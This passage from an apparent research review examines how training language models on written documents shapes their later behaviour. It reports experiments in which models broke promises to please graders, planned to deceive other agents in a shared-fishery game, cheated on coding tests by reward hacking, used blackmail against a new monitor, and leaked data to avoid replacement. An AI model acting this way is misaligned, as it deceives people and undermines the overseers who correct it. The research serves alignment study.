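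The later checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time after training on documents with the two preferences swapped. The earlier checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The implanted beliefs affected the later checkpoint much more, presumably because reinforcement learning had trained it to give more weight to graders' preferences.

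Both sets of documents lowered the earlier checkpoint's rate well below its original level, perhaps because both mention honesty so often. A researcher who had used only the set in which graders reward finishing the task might have concluded that believing this about graders makes the model more honest.

### Beliefs about users

Training on Kumar and colleagues' documents about users' motives changed what Qwen3-32B did as well as what it predicted. In one version of their money-sending game, the model first saw a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the other player had returned little. Models trained on the antisocial documents then sent an average of $0.08 to a person, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return. General caution about money would have lowered both amounts, so the difference looks like distrust of people, which the documents would support.

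Other results fit the documents less well. When the record showed ten generous exchanges with a user of AI assistants, prosocial and antisocial models both expected to get about $15 back if they sent the full $10. But the prosocial models sent about $8.60 and the antisocial ones about $3.70. If training had changed their behavior only by changing the return they expected, they should have sent similar amounts.

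The antisocial models also attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while the other models did so for at most 2%. The antisocial models helped slightly less with harmless requests but more with malicious ones, although we would expect a suspicious model to be more careful about whom it helps. On a scale from refusal to direct assistance, they averaged 0.27 for malicious requests, compared with 0.03 for the original model.

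The largest effects came from a simulated fishery. Five agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave each month doubles, up to 100 tons. If each takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills. With one antisocial model among four copies of the original, none of 15 groups sustained the fishery for 12 months. In the first month, the antisocial model took 23 tons on average, and in every run it privately planned to mislead the others. With a prosocial model in its place, 14 of 15 groups lasted the full 12 months.

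Expecting others to overfish might lead a model to fish heavily while it can, but wouldn't explain why it would lie about its catch. Perhaps the model took on the character of the people it had read about. The difference between the antisocial and prosocial models' activations did point toward roles such as saboteur and spy, but steering the models in that direction changed the amount of money they sent by at most $0.09.

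Descriptions of badly behaved AI don't seem to be the cause either. Kumar and colleagues wrote another antisocial set that avoided describing how assistants behave, and groups that included one model trained on it also collapsed. They also trained a model on documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) about misaligned AI. That model rarely planned to deceive the others, and 5 of its 15 groups survived.

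Some of the harm came from the training itself, regardless of the claims in the documents. Every group made up entirely of the original model lasted the full year, but only 6 of 15 all-prosocial groups did.

### Changed opinions without changed actions

In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on political conversations affected behavior, but training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis had no comparable effect. Based on this difference, the paper suggests that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than beliefs learned as facts.

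One possible reason is that a fact about chicken farms matters to a task only if the model recognizes that the task involves chickens and gives weight to how farms treat them. The political conversations expressed opinions directly, so the model had fewer inferences to make. The antisocial documents describe the people the model talks to, so the belief is relevant to almost any request. But the studies differ in both subject and format, so we can't tell which difference matters.

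Documents about good conduct can also fail to produce it, as in OpenAI's agent tests. Those documents, from *Alignment Pretraining*, had little consistent effect in conversation either. On most chat tests, documents about well-behaved AIs and documents about badly behaved ones gave similar results, and both left the model at least as aligned as no documents did. The researchers suggest that either set may have helped by making alignment more salient, in which case how the AIs in the documents behaved hardly mattered.

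### A belief that made later training worse

Jose and Stastny used their documents about helpful reward hacking to try to control what a model would learn later. Models that learn to hack apparently become misaligned because they learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character. Inoculation prompting, which describes hacking as acceptable in the training prompt, prevents this, but documents might work even if someone else controls the later training.

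For that later training, Jose and Stastny used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which a model could pass by cheating. The prompt described two ways to cheat: ending the program before the tests run, or writing the expected outputs into the code. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these problems, with and without the documents.

They measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Eight came from an automated auditor that put the model in many scenarios. The other two measured how often the model behaved badly when it could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and when it could frame a colleague for breaking trading rules.

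The documents had implanted the belief according to every test, including downstream tasks and causal implications questions adapted from Slocum and colleagues. The model also rated its own hacking more favorably than the original model did. Jose and Stastny kept ambiguous answers in the denominator, so the high scores don't come from excluding them.

After learning to hack, all four runs with the documents scored as more misaligned than any of the five without them. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, so the p-value of 0.008 (1/126) is the lowest this comparison could give.

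These scores exaggerate the effect of learning to hack, because the documents had already made the model look worse. Its score on the blackmail test rose from about 0 to about 0.9 before any reinforcement learning, which adds 0.09 to an average of ten scores. Jose and Stastny therefore repeated the analysis without that test:

| | Before learning to hack | After learning to hack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
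| Without the documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| With the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

Learning to hack raised misalignment about four times as much in the model with the documents as in the model without them. When the researchers trained the model with the documents on versions of the problems without loopholes, its misalignment score rose only to 0.334, so most of the increase came from the hacking. That model learned to hack sooner, but by the final checkpoint nearly all the hacking runs in both groups cheated almost every time, so a difference in how much they cheated doesn't explain the result.

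The documents may not have matched the later training closely enough. One published sample, an essay dated 2035, describes researchers coming to value AI systems that find loopholes and report them, and contrasts this with exploiting loopholes silently. The model in training exploited loopholes without reporting them, so if it had absorbed the essay, it might have classed its own behavior as the bad kind. The model approved of its own hacking, which counts against this explanation, but Jose and Stastny accept that documents about the specific hacks might have worked better.

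### New associations and old ones

Jose and Stastny conclude that at this scale, documents can create a new association but can't override an old one that is about as deep. Their evidence includes a positive control, which tested whether documents could affect later learning at all. They wrote about 19,000 documents that describe reward-hacking AIs as consequentialists, meaning that they judge actions by their outcomes. The original model didn't strongly associate reward hacking with consequentialism, and learning to hack hardly changed its ethical reasoning. When the model trained on the documents and then learned to hack, it gave consequentialist reasons much more often. Training on the documents alone didn't have this effect.

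Other researchers have created new associations with much less text. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 documents about each of three invented characters, giving each character two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After training on the documents alone, the models rarely or never showed either habit. But when the researchers went on to train a model to explain science in Ducky's style, it also began urging users to let their friendships fade. Across the three characters and two models, the second habit appeared in 23% to 93% of responses. It did not appear in models that had never seen the documents.

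When the researchers trained one of the models in a different habit, such as another style of explaining science, the second habit appeared in at most 10% of responses. Some of this selectivity may come directly from the documents. The instructions for writing the documents about a character who likes owls and acacia trees included the claim that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree.

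A new association might also counteract an old one. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a token with no previous meaning to a model's vocabulary and trained the model on documents they had written, in which AIs misbehave only when that token marks the context. They then trained the model to give dangerous advice with the token in its system prompt, and tested it without the token. It gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained with similar prompts but without the documents. On broader tests, the misalignment rates were 17% and 41%, respectively.

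This partly succeeded where Jose and Stastny's documents failed, but prompts similar to those used in training brought back some of the misbehavior, and the benefit did not carry over reliably to a smaller or a larger model. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked at least as well.

Jose and Stastny's two experiments differ both in the age of the association and in what the documents had to do. The documents about consequentialism had to add an effect, while those about acceptable hacking had to prevent one. A model can learn that hacking is helpful and still keep what it learned earlier about hacking and bad character, and later training could strengthen either association. The researchers describe the distinction between new and old associations as a simplification.

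A cleaner experiment would create the old association with documents as well. Researchers could teach several copies of a model about Ducky, using more documents for some copies than for others. They could then train every copy on the same number of documents in which Ducky encourages friendships, followed by the rubber-duck style. If the later documents worked only in copies with a weak first association, the strength of that association would be the obstacle. If they failed in every copy, documents might be poor at removing associations of any strength.

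The failure might also disappear with more training. Jose and Stastny used about 200 million tokens, ten times what Slocum and colleagues used for one claim, but pretraining uses hundreds of billions or trillions. They also trained with LoRA instead of adjusting all the weights, and tested only one model and one set of coding problems. Training on a developer's full description of how its model should behave probably involves more text and could have a deeper effect.

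### Documents that explain later examples

This kind of description is called a model spec. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discuss a spec and then on conversations that conform to it. Midtraining here means a stage between pretraining and training as an assistant.

Their simplest experiment trained two copies of a model on the same conversations, in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things or for American things. Before this training, one copy read documents that explain the preferences by affordability, and the other read documents that explain them by American values. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art and transportation, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

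Li and colleagues also tested the method on models acting as email agents that discover they may be replaced and can prevent it by harmful means, such as leaking company data. Documents and conversations together reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it only to 48% and 14%, respectively. But with far more of these conversations, Qwen3-32B's rate fell to nearly zero without the documents.

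The documents and the conversations supported the same behavior, so the documents did not have to overcome the conversations. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the later examples disagree slightly with the documents. In their test, a model chooses which ship to send on a trade route, either by following an invented charter of rules or by maximizing profit. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, on 190 million tokens about the charter and then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

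Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored profit cut this to 13%. A default preference for profit can't fully explain the drop, because in a model trained on documents about maximizing profit, replacing 2% of the examples with ones that favored the charter cut profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%. The first model still endorsed the charter about as often as before when asked about it in conversation, so a test based on direct questions would have missed the change.

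The documents only partly made up for missing examples, even when no other examples conflicted with them. Two of the charter's seven rules appeared in the documents but not in the later examples. The documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's adherence to these two rules from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents that showed models following those rules with ones that only described this behavior.

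### What separates the successes from the failures?

No single difference explains all these results. The o3 experiment shows that motive matters, because claims about graders had far more effect on the checkpoint that seemed to care more about graders. A lack of motive might also explain why documents about factory farming changed opinions but not actions. It can't explain the charter result, because the model had already acted on the charter before a few examples led it to favor profit.

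That failure seems to depend on later training. The cheese conversations were compatible with two sets of values, and the documents determined which one the model learned. The examples favoring profit contradicted the charter, and even a small number of them outweighed a very large number of documents. This suggests that documents guide a model well when its later training is compatible with more than one set of values, but much less well when even a little of that training contradicts them.

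Jose and Stastny's result needs another explanation, because the later training rewarded the same behavior that their documents present as acceptable. The most likely obstacle is the model's old association between cheating and bad character, although the documents' emphasis on reporting loopholes may have contributed. If the old association was the obstacle, a developer would need to know what a model already associates with a behavior before trying to change that behavior's meaning.

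Tests of a finished SDF model can miss all these effects. The model trained on documents about Ducky showed neither habit at first, and the model trained on documents about helpful hacking passed every belief test before it became more misaligned. To learn how an implanted claim will affect conduct, researchers could give copies of the model short rounds of further training: one that supports the claim, one that leaves its truth open, and one that includes a few examples that contradict it.
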